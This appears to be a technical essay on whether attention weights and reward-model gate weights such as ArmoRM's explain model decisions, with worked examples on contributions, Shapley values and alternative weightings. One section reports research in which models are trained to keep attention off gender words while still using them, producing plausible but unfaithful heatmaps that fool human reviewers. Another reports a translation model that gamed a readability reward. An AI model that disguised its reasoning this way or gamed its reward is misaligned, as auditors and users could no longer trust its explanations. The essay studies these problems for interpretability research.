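$$\max_{\alpha}\ \mathrm{JSD}(\alpha,\hat\alpha)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{TVD}\big(\hat y(\alpha),\hat y(\hat\alpha)\big)\le\epsilon$$

Here $\hat\alpha$ is the model's own set of weights. TVD is total variation distance, which for a two-way classifier is the change in probability, and $\epsilon$ is the largest change allowed, 0.01 for classification and 0.05 for question answering. JSD, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, measures how far apart two sets of weights are. It is 0 for identical sets and 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, for sets that put their weight on entirely different words. Reversing a 90–10 split between two words gives 0.37. The full search looks for several alternatives at once and favours ones that also differ from each other.

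The search often reached divergences close to the maximum. In the film review, it moved the emphasis from "waste" to "was", and the probability of a positive review stayed at 0.01. Jain and Wallace argue that the two words cannot both be responsible for the prediction, so a heatmap that highlights either one is misleading.

Diabetes was an exception, the case in which attention behaved most like an explanation. When the model had inferred that a patient was diabetic, shuffling the weights changed the output considerably, and the search could not find very different weights that preserved it. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words in these summaries are near-certain signs of the diagnosis, so the model's output drops when those words lose their weight.

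### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, find the correlation results convincing but dispute the exclusivity experiments. The component that computes the attention weights is trained together with the rest of the model, but Jain and Wallace detached the weights from it and adjusted them separately for each text. No single model produces all of these altered weights, so Wiegreffe and Pinter do not consider them a rival explanation. Jain and Wallace acknowledge part of this, writing that the trained component might be unlikely to output the weights they found.

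Wiegreffe and Pinter also consider the search too easy. An average IMDB review in this dataset has 179 words, and the model reduces them to one number, so it would be surprising if only one set of 179 weights produced that number. Similarly, on a smaller scale, different sets of a gate's 19 weights could produce the same score gap. They add that people offer attention weights as an explanation of a prediction, not as the only possible one. Wiegreffe and Pinter propose four tests of their own.

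If a model predicts just as well when every word has the same weight, then attention contributes little, and shuffling the weights shouldn't hurt the predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter tested this by training models with uniform weights and comparing F1 scores, which account for both missed cases and false alarms. The score fell from 0.775 with learned weights to 0.706 with uniform weights on Diabetes, and from 0.902 to 0.879 on IMDB, but only from 0.964 to 0.960 on AG News. They reasoned that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it", so they dropped AG News and the other news dataset from the remaining tests.

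Two training runs that differ only in their random seed can end with different attention weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter did eight such runs per dataset to see how much variation is normal. The weights hardly changed between runs on SST, a set of short film-review sentences, but changed a lot on the non-diabetic summaries. Finding very different weights on the summaries is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears.

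**Weights reused in a simpler network.** Wiegreffe and Pinter froze the BiLSTM's attention weights and used them in a network that processes each word separately, which they trained to predict the same labels. Arbitrary weights would not help a different network. The table gives the F1 scores with these weights and with three alternatives.

| Weights given to the simpler network | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
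|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Taken from the BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Taken from the trained adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On all four datasets, the simpler network performed better with the BiLSTM's weights than with uniform weights or weights it learned itself. The BiLSTM's weights must therefore contain some information about which words matter for the label.

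**A trained adversary.** The last row of the table comes from the test that answers Jain and Wallace most directly. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete second model, $a$, to imitate the predictions of the original, $b$, while using different attention weights. For each text, its loss is

$$\mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_a,\hat y_b)-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a\,\|\,\alpha_b)$$

The KL term is another measure of the difference between two sets of weights, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly training rewards a larger difference. The adversary uses one set of parameters to produce the weights for every text, so training can't tune the weights for each text separately.

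On IMDB, one adversarial model had attention weights that diverged from the original model's by 0.405 on average, but its F1 score of 0.906 was just as good. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that attention can be manipulated, but that adjusting the weights for one text at a time greatly exaggerates how much.

Their full results support Jain and Wallace more on some datasets than on others. With a larger $\lambda$, an IMDB adversary reached a divergence of 0.615, close to the maximum, and still scored 0.905. On Diabetes, an adversary that reached 0.646 scored only 0.690, which is worse than a model with no learned attention. Whether very different weights can work as well therefore depends on the dataset, even when a whole model has to produce them.

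The simpler network is also a weaker test of faithfulness than it seems. It scored 0.700 with the IMDB adversary's weights, against 0.863 with uniform weights. The low score shows that the adversary's weights emphasize uninformative words, but they may still reflect what the adversary did, because its BiLSTM may have carried the useful information to those words before attention weighted them. The test measures whether weights identify words that predict the label, which depends partly on the data. The comparison between PrefPalette's weights and community preferences had the same limitation.

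### How much depends on the word "explanation"

Wiegreffe and Pinter trace much of the disagreement to the word "explanation". Some researchers want only a plausible account of a decision, much like the reasons people give for their past actions. Several such accounts can be acceptable at once, so finding an alternative set of weights does not refute the first. The right way to test plausibility is to ask people, which Jain and Wallace did not do. Other researchers want a faithful account. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept exclusivity as a well-defined requirement for faithfulness, and they say the adversarial attention weights they found are a reason for caution for anyone looking to attention for one true account.

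A faithful explanation need not be exclusive. If a second model reaches the same prediction with different weights, that doesn't show that the first model's weights misdescribe the first model, just as a judge's reasons aren't false because another judge reached the same verdict for different ones. Changing the weights inside one model is more informative. If the prediction stays the same under almost any weights, the particular weights the model used didn't decide it, even though they entered the calculation. Jain and Wallace's experiments are good evidence for this narrower conclusion.

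### Removing the items with the largest weights

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, applied a less demanding test, which ignored the original words and checked only whether attention weights correctly rank the hidden states by importance. They set a weight to zero, rescaled the others to sum to one, and ran the final layer again. Their models classified questions by topic and predicted review ratings.

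Removing the item with the largest weight nearly always had more effect than removing a random item, as it should, but the effect was often small. In a model that attends to whole sentences, removing the top sentence of a Yahoo Answers question changed the predicted topic about 9% of the time, compared with about 2% for a random sentence. Serrano and Smith think one reason is repetition, since a question about sport, for example, may contain several sentences that each reveal the topic.

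Serrano and Smith then removed items one at a time, starting with the largest attention weight, until the decision changed. A good ranking should need few removals. For comparison, they also ranked the items by gradient, the rate at which the model's confidence in its decision changes with each weight. In ten of their 16 models with an encoder, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than attention for more than half of the test texts. In models without an encoder, attention did about as well as gradients or better. Ranking by the weight multiplied by the gradient often did best. They conclude that attention is a noisy guide to importance.

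Jain and Wallace found the same dependence on the encoder by a different method, which makes it the most reliable result of the dispute. Attention weights are better explanations when each weighted item contains only the information its label suggests.

### Weights trained to mislead

An auditor who checks a model by reading its weights has to assume that nobody has trained the weights to look innocent. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, tested how hard that would be. They marked certain words as forbidden and added a penalty to the training loss:

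$$-\lambda\log\big(1-\alpha^{\top}m\big)$$

where $m$ is 1 for forbidden words and 0 for the rest, so $\alpha^{\top}m$ is the total weight on forbidden words. The penalty grows as that total rises. Nothing in it stops the model from using the forbidden words in some other way.

In one task, models read short biographies and decided whether the subject was a surgeon or another kind of physician. Pruthi and colleagues removed most of the female surgeons and male physicians from the data so that gender became a useful clue. An ordinary BiLSTM put 50.3% of its attention on words such as "she" and "Mr" and was right 96.4% of the time. With the penalty on attention to these words, that share fell below 0.01% and accuracy was 96.7%. A model trained on biographies without gender words reached only 93.3%, so the penalised model was almost certainly still using gender. On a sentiment task, however,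 the smaller models lost accuracy when the penalty reduced their attention to the targeted words.

Three graduate students then looked at heatmaps for 50 biographies from each model. They judged that gender had influenced 66% of the ordinary model's predictions and none of the penalised model's. They also rated, on a scale of 1 to 4, how well the highlighted words captured what drove the predictions. The misleading heatmaps scored 2.67 and the ordinary ones 3.00. Three people is a very small sample, but the misleading heatmaps are a clear case of an explanation that is plausible and unfaithful.

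The models kept their accuracy in two ways. BiLSTMs passed the information to neighbouring words before attention was applied. Pruthi and colleagues confirmed this on a related task, predicting the subject's gender. They set the weights on gender words to exactly zero after training, and the BiLSTM was still right more than 99% of the time. A simpler model had no encoder to pass information between words. Instead, the vectors for the forbidden words grew longer during training, so those words could still make a large contribution with a tiny weight.

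### The size of what the weight multiplies

*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) found the opposite pattern, large weights with little effect, in BERT, an ordinary Google language model that had not been trained to deceive. BERT has 12 layers with 12 attention mechanisms in each. Earlier researchers had noticed that it puts very large weights on the marker that separates two passages of text, yet changing those weights hardly affects its predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues measured the length of each weighted vector, $\|\alpha f(x)\|$, where $f(x)$ is the vector that the weight $\alpha$ multiplies. The separator's $f(x)$ tended to be short where its weight was large (rank correlation −0.69), so the two largely offset each other and the separator contributed little.

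They also tested their measure on a German-to-English translation system, using attention to work out which German word each English word came from and comparing the answers with alignments made by people. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% using weights alone and 25.0% using the weight multiplied by the vector. The gain is modest, but it supports the idea that a contribution depends on the vector as well as the weight.

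In 2026, Wang, Mu and colleagues objected to interpreting a reward model's routing weights on their own. Kobayashi and colleagues had made much the same point about attention weights six years earlier.

### A 2026 experiment inside ArmoRM

Nadaf ran a comparable test on ArmoRM itself in 2026, but on the backbone rather than the gate. Each of the backbone's 32 layers adds two vectors to a running total, one from an attention block and one from a feed-forward block. The final features are therefore an exact sum, and multiplying each part by a reward direction gives that part's share of the score. Nadaf then swapped one block's output between the preferred and rejected responses, ran the rest of the model again, and compared the resulting change in score with that block's share.

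The two measures ranked the blocks almost independently, with an average rank correlation of −0.027 in ArmoRM and −0.256 in Skywork-Reward, an ordinary reward model of the same size. Changing a block affects later layers, and other blocks can supply the same information, so a block's share of the sum poorly predicts the effect of changing it. The ArmoRM correlation also depends on the library's averaged reward direction, which ignores the gate.

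No layers come after the gate, so this failure can't happen there. The result matters for tracing an objective score back through the backbone to find what produced it, because a second exact sum inside the model gives no shortcut.

### Running the tests on a gate

The results of the attention studies don't carry over directly to gates. An attention weight multiplies a vector labeled only by the word at its position, while a gate weight multiplies a single score trained to match ratings of a named quality. If that training makes the score measure the named quality, a gate resembles attention in the models without an encoder, where attention did fairly well. If the 19 objective scores mostly measure the same thing, a gate is closer to attention in the BiLSTM, where the word labels were misleading because each hidden state also held information from other words.

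The gate also has a disadvantage compared with attention, because its weights depend only on the prompt and cannot change with the text that the model is judging, as attention weights can.

The table gives a version of each test for a model like ArmoRM. The analogy with attention is weaker where a gate doesn't have the problem that attention had, and stronger where the problem is at least as bad for a gate.

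| Test on attention weights | Version for a reward gate | How well the analogy holds |
|---|---|---|
| Compare weights with gradients | Compare each gate weight with the gradient of the final score with respect to that corrected objective score | Weaker: the two are equal by definition, so a gate always passes and the test shows nothing |
| Compare weights with leave-one-out scores | Drop one objective and record the change in the final score gap | Weaker: no layers follow the gate, so the change is exactly that objective's contribution |
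| Shuffle the weights | Shuffle the 19 gate weights and count how often the preferred response changes | Weaker: the items have names, so moving weight from safety to code style has a clear meaning |
| Search for very different weights with the same output | Search for very different gate weights with the same score gap | Similar for one pair; weaker if the new weights must work for every pair of responses to the prompt |
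| Replace the weights with uniform ones | Replace the gate with equal or fixed weights and measure accuracy | Similar |
| Retrain with new random seeds | Retrain only the gate with new seeds | Weaker: the objective scores stay frozen, so all the variation comes from the gate |
| Reuse the weights in a simpler network | Use the gate weights to combine another model's scores on the same objectives | Weaker: shared names make the transfer easy to interpret |
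| Train an adversary | Train a second gate to give the same preferences with different weights | Weaker: the gate never sees the responses, so it cannot tailor the weights to a pair |
| Remove the item with the largest weight | Set the largest gate weight to zero and see whether the winner changes | Stronger: the gate cannot tell whether the responses differ on that objective |
| Train misleading weights | Penalise the gate for putting weight on a chosen objective | Weaker while the scores stay frozen, but an overlapping objective can take over |
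| Multiply the weight by the vector's length | Multiply the effective coefficient by the score gap | Stronger: the gate weight contains no information about the size of the gap |

The gradient row follows from a remark by Kobayashi and colleagues that the gradient of a weighted sum with respect to one of its items is that item's weight. A developer who checks a gate weight against a gradient at this level is therefore measuring the same number twice, which doesn't confirm it.

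Several of these tests would take little compute. Wang, Xiong and colleagues trained ArmoRM's gate on a single graphics card in 10,000 steps, using features they had already saved, so retraining it with eight seeds is a small job. The uniform-weights test is worth running early, because Lou and colleagues removed the gate from URM with little loss of accuracy. If the same were true of ArmoRM, its gate weights would come from a component that adds little to its accuracy.

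The misleading-weights test needs slightly different reasoning from the original. The linear layer is frozen, so training only the gate can't inflate an objective's scores to make up for a small weight. A small weight therefore rules out a large contribution from that objective's score. It doesn't rule out an influence from the quality the objective is named after, because a gate could put almost no weight on ultrafeedback-honesty and still favour honest responses through ultrafeedback-truthfulness.

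### Between the two positions

For gates, the evidence supports a position between "attention is explanation" and its denial. Gate weights may explain what counts most in scoring responses to a given kind of prompt, but not why one response beat another or which features of the winning text raised its score.

Gate weights are best suited to supporting the claim about priorities, because both the weights and the claim concern only the prompt. The claim still needs evidence that the weights stay similar after retraining and that the model becomes less accurate on those prompts without them. Jain and Wallace's results for a single prediction don't refute this kind of claim, since a priority can be real without being decisive in every case.

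The other two kinds of claim still need score gaps and experiments on the text. Suppose every retrained version of a gate puts half its weight on beavertails-is-safe when a prompt asks how to make a weapon, and accuracy on such prompts falls when the gate is removed. A developer could then fairly say that the model prioritises its safety score on requests for weapons, but the weight would be the same if the response with the instructions had won.

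## Whether a large weight means a large contribution

A dimension can have a large weight and still contribute little to a preference if both answers score about the same on it. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) defines an ideal weight as one that "captures the importance of that dimension in the current comparison scenario". Its example is a question that needs factual knowledge, where accuracy should have far more weight than politeness because a polite but wrong answer normally loses to a plain, correct one. Accuracy decides that comparison because one of the answers is wrong. If both are right, accuracy can't separate them, and politeness may decide the comparison despite its small weight.

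### A weight multiplied by a gap

Write $\Delta_i$ for the score gap between two responses on objective $i$. With the verbosity correction written out, ArmoRM's final gap is

$$R(x,y_1)-R(x,y_2)=\sum_i g_i(x)\,\big(\Delta_i-\lambda_i\,\Delta_{\text{verbose}}\big)$$

Setting every $\lambda_i$ to zero removes the verbosity correction, and each objective then contributes $g_i\Delta_i$. If the two responses get the same score on an objective, it contributes nothing, however large its weight.

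In an invented example, someone asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. The gate gives safety a weight of 0.6, correctness 0.3, style 0.1 and verbosity 0. Responses A and B both give safe advice and get the same safety score. A scores 0.20 higher on correctness, and B scores 0.30 higher on style.

| Objective | Gate weight | Score gap (A minus B) | Contribution | Final gap without this objective |
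|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | +0.03 |
| Correctness | 0.3 | +0.20 | +0.06 | −0.03 |
| Style | 0.1 | −0.30 | −0.03 | +0.06 |

A wins by 0.03. Safety has twice the weight of correctness, but A still wins without safety, while B wins without correctness. In general, removing an objective reverses the preference only if its contribution has the same sign as the final gap and is larger in magnitude. Rescaling the remaining weights to sum to one doesn't change the winner, because it multiplies the remaining gap by a positive number.

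The safety weight describes how much a difference in safety would count for this prompt, even though these two responses did not differ on safety. A lead of 0.10 on safety would offset a deficit of 0.20 on correctness. If B had recommended mixing bleach with ammonia and fallen 0.5 behind on safety, that alone would have added 0.30 to A's lead.

### Two exact breakdowns of one result

Now suppose that A is also the more detailed response and leads by 0.10 on verbosity. Let the correction constants be 0.5 for safety, 0.4 for correctness and 0.2 for style. The effective coefficient for verbosity is

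$$c_{\text{verbose}}=0-(0.6\times0.5+0.3\times0.4+0.1\times0.2)=-0.44$$

A's lead on verbosity therefore lowers A's score relative to B's by 0.044. The final gap falls from +0.03 to −0.014, so B wins because of an objective whose gate weight is zero.

There are two ways to split the −0.014. Multiplying each raw score gap by its effective coefficient puts the whole penalty in the verbosity row. Multiplying each corrected score gap by its gate weight spreads the penalty over the objectives it came from.

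| Objective | Split by raw scores | Split by corrected scores |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 0 | −0.030 |
| Correctness | +0.060 | +0.048 |
| Style | −0.030 | −0.032 |
| Verbosity | −0.044 | 0 |
| Final gap | −0.014 | −0.014 |

Both columns are exact, but each leads to a different explanation of B's win. In the first, A lost mainly because it was verbose. In the second, verbosity contributed nothing, and safety counted against A even though the two responses tied on safety.

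There is an argument for the second column, even though it looks like a bookkeeping error. Verbose responses tend to score higher on most objectives, so if A is more verbose than B but only ties with it on safety, A is a little less safe than an equally verbose response would usually be. On this view, the corrected score is the better measure of safety.

The choice also determines whether the removal test shows that safety decided the preference. If a developer sets the gate weight for safety to zero, this also removes safety's share of the verbosity penalty, so the final gap becomes +0.016 and A wins. If the developer keeps the effective coefficients and removes only the raw safety term, the result doesn't change, because that term was already zero.

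The raw split is probably better for most readers, because its scores are named after the attributes annotators rated and it lists a penalty for verbosity under verbosity. The corrected split is the right one for a developer who plans to edit the gate. A report of contributions needs to state which split it uses.

### Objectives with different spreads

Weights also depend on the units of the scores they multiply. Suppose a developer doubled every score on one objective, halved its weight, and rescaled all the weights to sum to one. Every preference would stay the same, but that objective would look less important.

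Wang, Xiong and colleagues put the ratings on a common scale, which gives the objectives the same range but not the same spread. BeaverTails safety ratings take only the two end values, while HelpSteer ratings can take five. The predicted scores also differ in spread, because predictions from a linear regression vary less than the ratings it was fitted to, especially where the features predict those ratings poorly. A weight of 0.2 therefore contributes less on an objective that the backbone can hardly predict.

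Spread can also change with the prompt. In Nadaf's measurements on ArmoRM, the mean gap was 0.10 on 200 pairs that test safety and 0.02 on 200 pairs that test correctness. His library does not use the gate, so the fivefold difference comes entirely from the objective scores.

Developers who train language models on several rewards at once have run into the same problem. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, studied GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples a group of responses to each prompt and favours those whose total reward is above the group's average. The advantage $A$ is a response's distance above that average, measured in standard deviations. They show that for a large group, the correlation between reward $i$ and the advantage is

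$$\mathrm{Corr}(R_i,A)=\frac{\sigma_i^2+\sum_{j\ne i}\mathrm{Cov}(R_i,R_j)}{\sigma\,\sigma_i}$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of reward $i$ and $\sigma$ is that of the total. If the rewards are uncorrelated, this reduces to $\sigma_i/\sigma$. Two such rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, added with equal weights, have correlations of about 0.20 and 0.98 with the advantage.

In ArmoRM, each term in the sum is a corrected score multiplied by its gate weight, so the term's standard deviation is the weight times the standard deviation of the corrected score. An objective with a weight of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.02 has the same influence as one with a weight of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.10.

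Ichihara and colleagues observed this effect when they trained a small Llama model to translate English into Japanese, using the sum of a translation quality score and a readability score as the reward. Under GRPO, average readability rose from 0.67 to 0.90, while translation quality fell from 0.65 to 0.60. One output was in simple English, with no Japanese, yet it scored 0.99 for readability. GPT-4o-mini, used as a judge, rated the trained model's translations better than the original model's only 35.6% of the time. When the researchers divided each reward by its standard deviation within the group before adding them, that figure rose to 68.8%.

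Equalising the spread may not be enough. *GDPO* (2026) reports that if one objective is much easier than the others, a language model often concentrates on it whatever the weights are. The weights had more of their intended effect after the researchers made the easier reward depend on the harder one. If every sampled response gets the same reward on an objective, that objective has no effect at any weight, like the tie on safety. Its advantage is zero for the whole group, as the formulas in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) show.

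A developer could make ArmoRM's weights easier to compare by multiplying each one by the standard deviation of its objective's score gaps on similar prompts. Each gap has to be between responses to the same prompt, because safety scores may differ greatly between a request for a weapon and a request for a recipe, but hardly at all between two answers to the recipe request. The product would be the typical size of an objective's contribution, which is a fairer summary of priorities than the weight. It still couldn't explain a particular comparison, where the gap may be far from typical.

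### The choice of zero

Adding a constant to an objective's scores can make the objective look more important without changing which response is preferred. If every safety score rose by 0.5, the safety term in the cleaning example would rise by 0.30 for both responses. Safety would look like a much larger part of each response's total score, but the gap between the two totals would stay the same.

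The zero point of ArmoRM's scores is somewhat arbitrary. The code on the model card converts the scores back to HelpSteer's scale of 0 to 4 by multiplying by 5 and subtracting 0.5. The lowest possible rating therefore corresponds to a score of 0.1, which still adds to the total.

The split of the imagined score into 40% helpfulness and 60% length is unreliable because it depends on where each scale starts. A comparison of two responses doesn't depend on those starting points.

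For a comparison, percentages are still harder to understand than the signed contributions, because contributions can have opposite signs. In the split by raw scores, correctness accounts for −429% of the final gap, style for 214% and verbosity for 314%.

### Shapley values

Researchers often use the Shapley value to divide a model's output fairly among its inputs. It is a method from game theory for sharing a team's payoff among its members. It adds the members one at a time, records how much the payoff changes as each joins, and averages each member's changes over every possible order.

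To apply it to a comparison, start with response B's scores on all the objectives and switch them one at a time to A's, keeping the effective coefficients fixed. Switching objective $i$ changes the final score by $c_i\Delta_i$, whichever objectives have already been switched. Every order gives the same number, so the average is

$$\phi_i=c_i(x)\,\big[r_i(x,y_A)-r_i(x,y_B)\big]$$

which is the contribution. For a weighted sum, then, the Shapley value needs only one multiplication. It doesn't settle the choice between the two splits, because applying the same procedure to the corrected scores produces the other column of the table.

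Analysts often use an average input as the baseline instead of a second response. For a linear model with independent inputs, *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) proves that an input's Shapley value is its coefficient multiplied by its distance from its average. Subtracting B's Shapley value from A's cancels the average and leaves the contribution again.

The calculation above changes one score and holds the rest fixed, but some scores, such as those for honesty and truthfulness, are likely to rise and fall together. An alternative, the observational Shapley value, accounts for this correlation by filling in each missing input with the value expected given the known inputs.

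*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) illustrates the difference with the model $f(x)=x_1+2x_2+3x_3$, where each input averages zero and the case to explain has all three equal to 1. With independent inputs, the Shapley values are 1, 2 and 3. If $x_2$ and $x_3$ have a correlation of $\rho$ and equal variances, working through the two orders gives

$$\phi_2=2+\tfrac{\rho}{2},\qquad \phi_3=3-\tfrac{\rho}{2}$$

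As the correlation approaches 1, both values approach 2.5, although the model still multiplies one input by 2 and the other by 3. An input that the model ignores can also get credit. If $f(x)=x_2$ and $x_1$ has correlation $\rho$ with $x_2$, then $x_1$ receives $\rho/2$ when both equal 1. In a reward model, an honesty score with a coefficient of zero could therefore receive nearly half the credit for a preference that depended only on truthfulness, if the two scores were strongly correlated.

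*Stabilizing Estimates of Shapley Values with Control Variates* (2023) gives a general formula for a linear model with normally distributed inputs, in which an input's Shapley value can depend on the coefficients of all the others.

*Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) recommends switching inputs independently to explain the model, and using the observational version to explore relationships in the data. By that rule, contributions are the right choice for finding which objective scores produced ArmoRM's preference.

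Switching scores independently can create combinations that never occur. Perhaps no real response would have both A's honesty score and B's truthfulness score. The final sum can still be computed for any set of scores, but the problem matters to a writer who wants to raise one score, because the same rewrite will probably change several.

### Reporting contributions instead of weights

Defenders of gated reward models can accept all this and report contributions instead of weights. The model card ranks objectives by coefficient size. Ranking them by contribution would require only a second response and one more multiplication.

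Wang, Mu and colleagues tested this idea on mixture-of-experts reward models with 20 unnamed experts. They had a language model describe each expert from the ten response pairs to which that expert contributed most. On Reddit data, one of these descriptions was of legal questions answered with statute citations and practical steps. Descriptions based on weights covered only the questions, such as requests for practical advice on legal or medical problems.

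They then compared three ways of choosing examples for the same trained model, using the top 1% to 10% of pairs for each expert. Agreement is the share of those pairs on which the expert and the whole model prefer the same response. The removal test measures how often removing the expert changes the model's preference.

| Pairs chosen by | Agreement with the whole model | Preference changes when the expert is removed |
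|---|---|---|
| Routing weight | 77.9% | 8.3% |
| Size of the expert's score gap | 85.6% | 7.5% |
| Size of the contribution | 93.4% | 7.9% |

Of the three methods, contributions do best on agreement, but all three do about equally well on removal. One likely reason is that a large contribution often comes with a large final gap. An expert that contributes 0.5 to a final gap of 2 has a big effect on the score, but removing it would not change the winner. Dividing an expert's contribution by the final gap and looking for results above 1 would be a better way to find the comparisons where removing that expert would change the winner.

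Agreement is also weak evidence without the removal test. When Wang, Mu and colleagues trained a model without the penalties that encourage experts to differ, the experts became nearly identical. Agreement reached 99.8%, but removing one expert changed only 0.02% of preferences. The removal test, however, can understate an expert's role. If 20 experts each supply a twentieth of the final gap, removing any one of them doesn't change the preference, even though together they determine it. Measuring contributions would credit each expert with a twentieth of the gap.

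The clearest evidence against judging an expert's contribution by its weight alone comes from an earlier kind of model, in which the training penalties apply to the routing weights. On Reddit data, experts agreed with the whole model on only 61.6% of the pairs where their weights were highest, compared with 50% expected by chance. On a more varied dataset, agreement was 87.9%. An expert with a large weight therefore often disagreed with the whole model's preference, and how often depended on the data.

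Experiments that edit the weights give more support for using them as explanations. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* used pairs in which the better response depends on the quality a user wants, such as clarity or creativity. For each quality, the researchers chose an expert by looking at the prompts that gave it the most weight, then raised its weight by hand. Giving that expert all the weight corrected more than 60% of the preferences the model had gotten wrong. Raising the weight of a randomly chosen expert also changed many preferences, so part of the effect came simply from the experts being different from one another.

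ArmoRM responded much less in a related experiment in the same work, in which the researchers retrained only the gate on 50 examples for each of seven qualities. Its overall accuracy rose by 0.63 points, compared with 25.81 for their own model, and didn't change on five of the seven qualities. The retraining may have barely changed ArmoRM's weights, or one response may often lead on every corrected score, in which case no set of non-negative weights can make it lose.

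### From objective scores to the text

A developer who reports contributions can still defend the claim that safety decided a particular comparison, if "safety" means the model's safety score. The developer can check the size and sign of the safety contribution, and whether the preference stays the same without it. These checks give exact answers once the developer has chosen between raw and corrected scores.

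Even contributions don't show what in the text caused the preference. Nadaf's probes suggest that ArmoRM rewards confident wording and heavier formatting, although he tested only two pairs for each. None of the 19 objectives is named after either quality. If the effect is real, it must come through the scores for other objectives, and a list of contributions would attribute it to those objectives.

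He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, tested claims of this kind on three ordinary reward models, including FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM, which supplied ArmoRM's backbone. A language model reads a prompt and two responses and proposes specific behaviours that might explain the higher score. Each proposal is then tested by rewriting the responses. Adding the behaviour to the lower-scoring response should raise its reward, and removing it from the higher-scoring response should lower its reward. The rewrites are meant to change nothing else.

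For FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM, only 35.6% of the reasons proposed by GPT-4o passed both tests. He and colleagues then trained smaller models to propose reasons, using the test results to teach them which kinds succeed. This stage of training raised the best model's pass rate from 32.3% to 48.4%. Clumsy rewrites may have caused some of the failures, but the results suggest that a reason should not be accepted just because it sounds right.

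The same tests would be more informative on ArmoRM. Rewriting a response leaves every coefficient unchanged, so the change in the final score splits exactly into changes in the objective scores. If making a refusal more polite raised its score by 0.02, a developer could see how much of the rise came from beavertails-is-safe and how much from ultrafeedback-helpfulness. If most of it came from the safety score, the developer would have reason to doubt that this score measures only safety.

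## Whether other weightings would score equally well

ArmoRM's weights, and every contribution calculated from them, come from one training run. A second gate might rank responses just as accurately while giving more weight to other objectives. A developer who read its weights would then give a different explanation for the same preferences. How far the second gate's weights could differ depends on how many comparisons it has to match.

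### One comparison

Take the cleaning-products question again, without the verbosity correction. Response A ties with B on safety, leads by 0.20 on correctness and trails by 0.30 on style. The original weights give A a lead of 0.03, and so do these two alternatives:

| Weighting | Safety | Correctness | Style | Final gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | +0.03 |
| Alternative 1 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0 | +0.03 |
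| Alternative 2 | 0 | 0.66 | 0.34 | +0.03 |

Safety can have 85% of the weight or none of it.

The 19 objective weights must sum to one and reproduce the final gap. Each condition removes one dimension, which leaves a 17-dimensional set of weightings that match the gap exactly. The exception is a pair with the same corrected gap on every objective, where any weights that sum to one give the same result.

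The most distant match is easy to find because the matching weightings form a region with flat sides, and the usual measures of distance reach their maximum at one of its corners. Each corner puts all the weight on at most two objectives. When there are two, one has a gap larger than the final gap and the other has a smaller one, and the weight is split so that their weighted gaps add up to the final gap. There are at most 90 such pairs, so a computer can check them all almost instantly.

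A weighting that uses only two objectives can reproduce any single ArmoRM preference exactly. Such a weighting is guaranteed to exist, so finding one is not evidence against the gate. Jain and Wallace's search over attention weights had a similar weakness. Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection to it also applies here, because no single gate has to produce all the weightings found for different preferences.

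### Many comparisons

Each additional response to the same prompt normally adds one condition on the weights, so knowing the exact gaps in final score among 19 responses would leave only one possible set of weights. The training data contain far fewer responses per prompt. UltraFeedback has four for each instruction, which gives three independent score gaps. Even if the gate had to match every gap exactly, a 15-dimensional set of weightings would remain.

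For most prompts, then, the weights depend heavily on what the gate learned from other prompts. The gate's layer sizes also imply about 6.3 million parameters, enough for many different functions to fit the same preferences.

Benchmark accuracy is a looser requirement than matching the gaps, because it depends only on which response wins. Without training anything, a developer can count the pairs in which one response leads on all 19 corrected scores and so wins under any gate. Any two gates will agree on at least these pairs. If they make up most of the test set, high agreement between two gates is little evidence that the gates weight the scores similarly.

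### How much a change in weights matters

To find out whether a different weighting works across many comparisons, a developer needs to know how far it moves the final gaps. Let $\delta$ be the list of corrected score gaps for one pair of responses. The weights $g$ give a final gap of $g^{\top}\delta$. If the weights change by $d$, whose entries sum to zero, the final gap changes by $d^{\top}\delta$. Squaring this and averaging over many pairs gives

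$$\mathbb{E}\big[(d^{\top}\delta)^2\big]=d^{\top}S\,d,\qquad S=\mathbb{E}\big[\delta\delta^{\top}\big]$$

The matrix $S$ is the second-moment matrix of the gaps. Its diagonal holds the mean squared gap on each objective, and its other entries hold the average product of the gaps on two objectives. The order of the two responses doesn't affect $S$, because swapping them reverses the sign of every gap, which leaves the squares and products unchanged.

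Suppose the gaps on two objectives each have a typical size of 1 and a correlation of $\rho$. Moving 0.3 of the weight from one to the other gives

$$d^{\top}S\,d=0.09\,(1+1-2\rho)=0.18\,(1-\rho)$$

The final gap typically changes by 0.42 if the objectives are uncorrelated and by 0.10 if they correlate at 0.94.

The next table assumes that the two objectives' weights start at 0.5 each and end at 0.2 and 0.8. The last column also assumes that the gaps are normally distributed.

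| Correlation between the gaps | Typical original final gap | Typical change | Pairs whose winner changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 | 0.42 | 17% |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.30 | 11% |
| 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 3% |
| 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 1% |

RewardBench has 2,985 pairs, according to Lou and colleagues, so a 3% change would reverse about 100 preferences. If about as many reversals corrected mistakes as introduced them, the benchmark score would hardly move, even though one objective now had four times the weight of the other.

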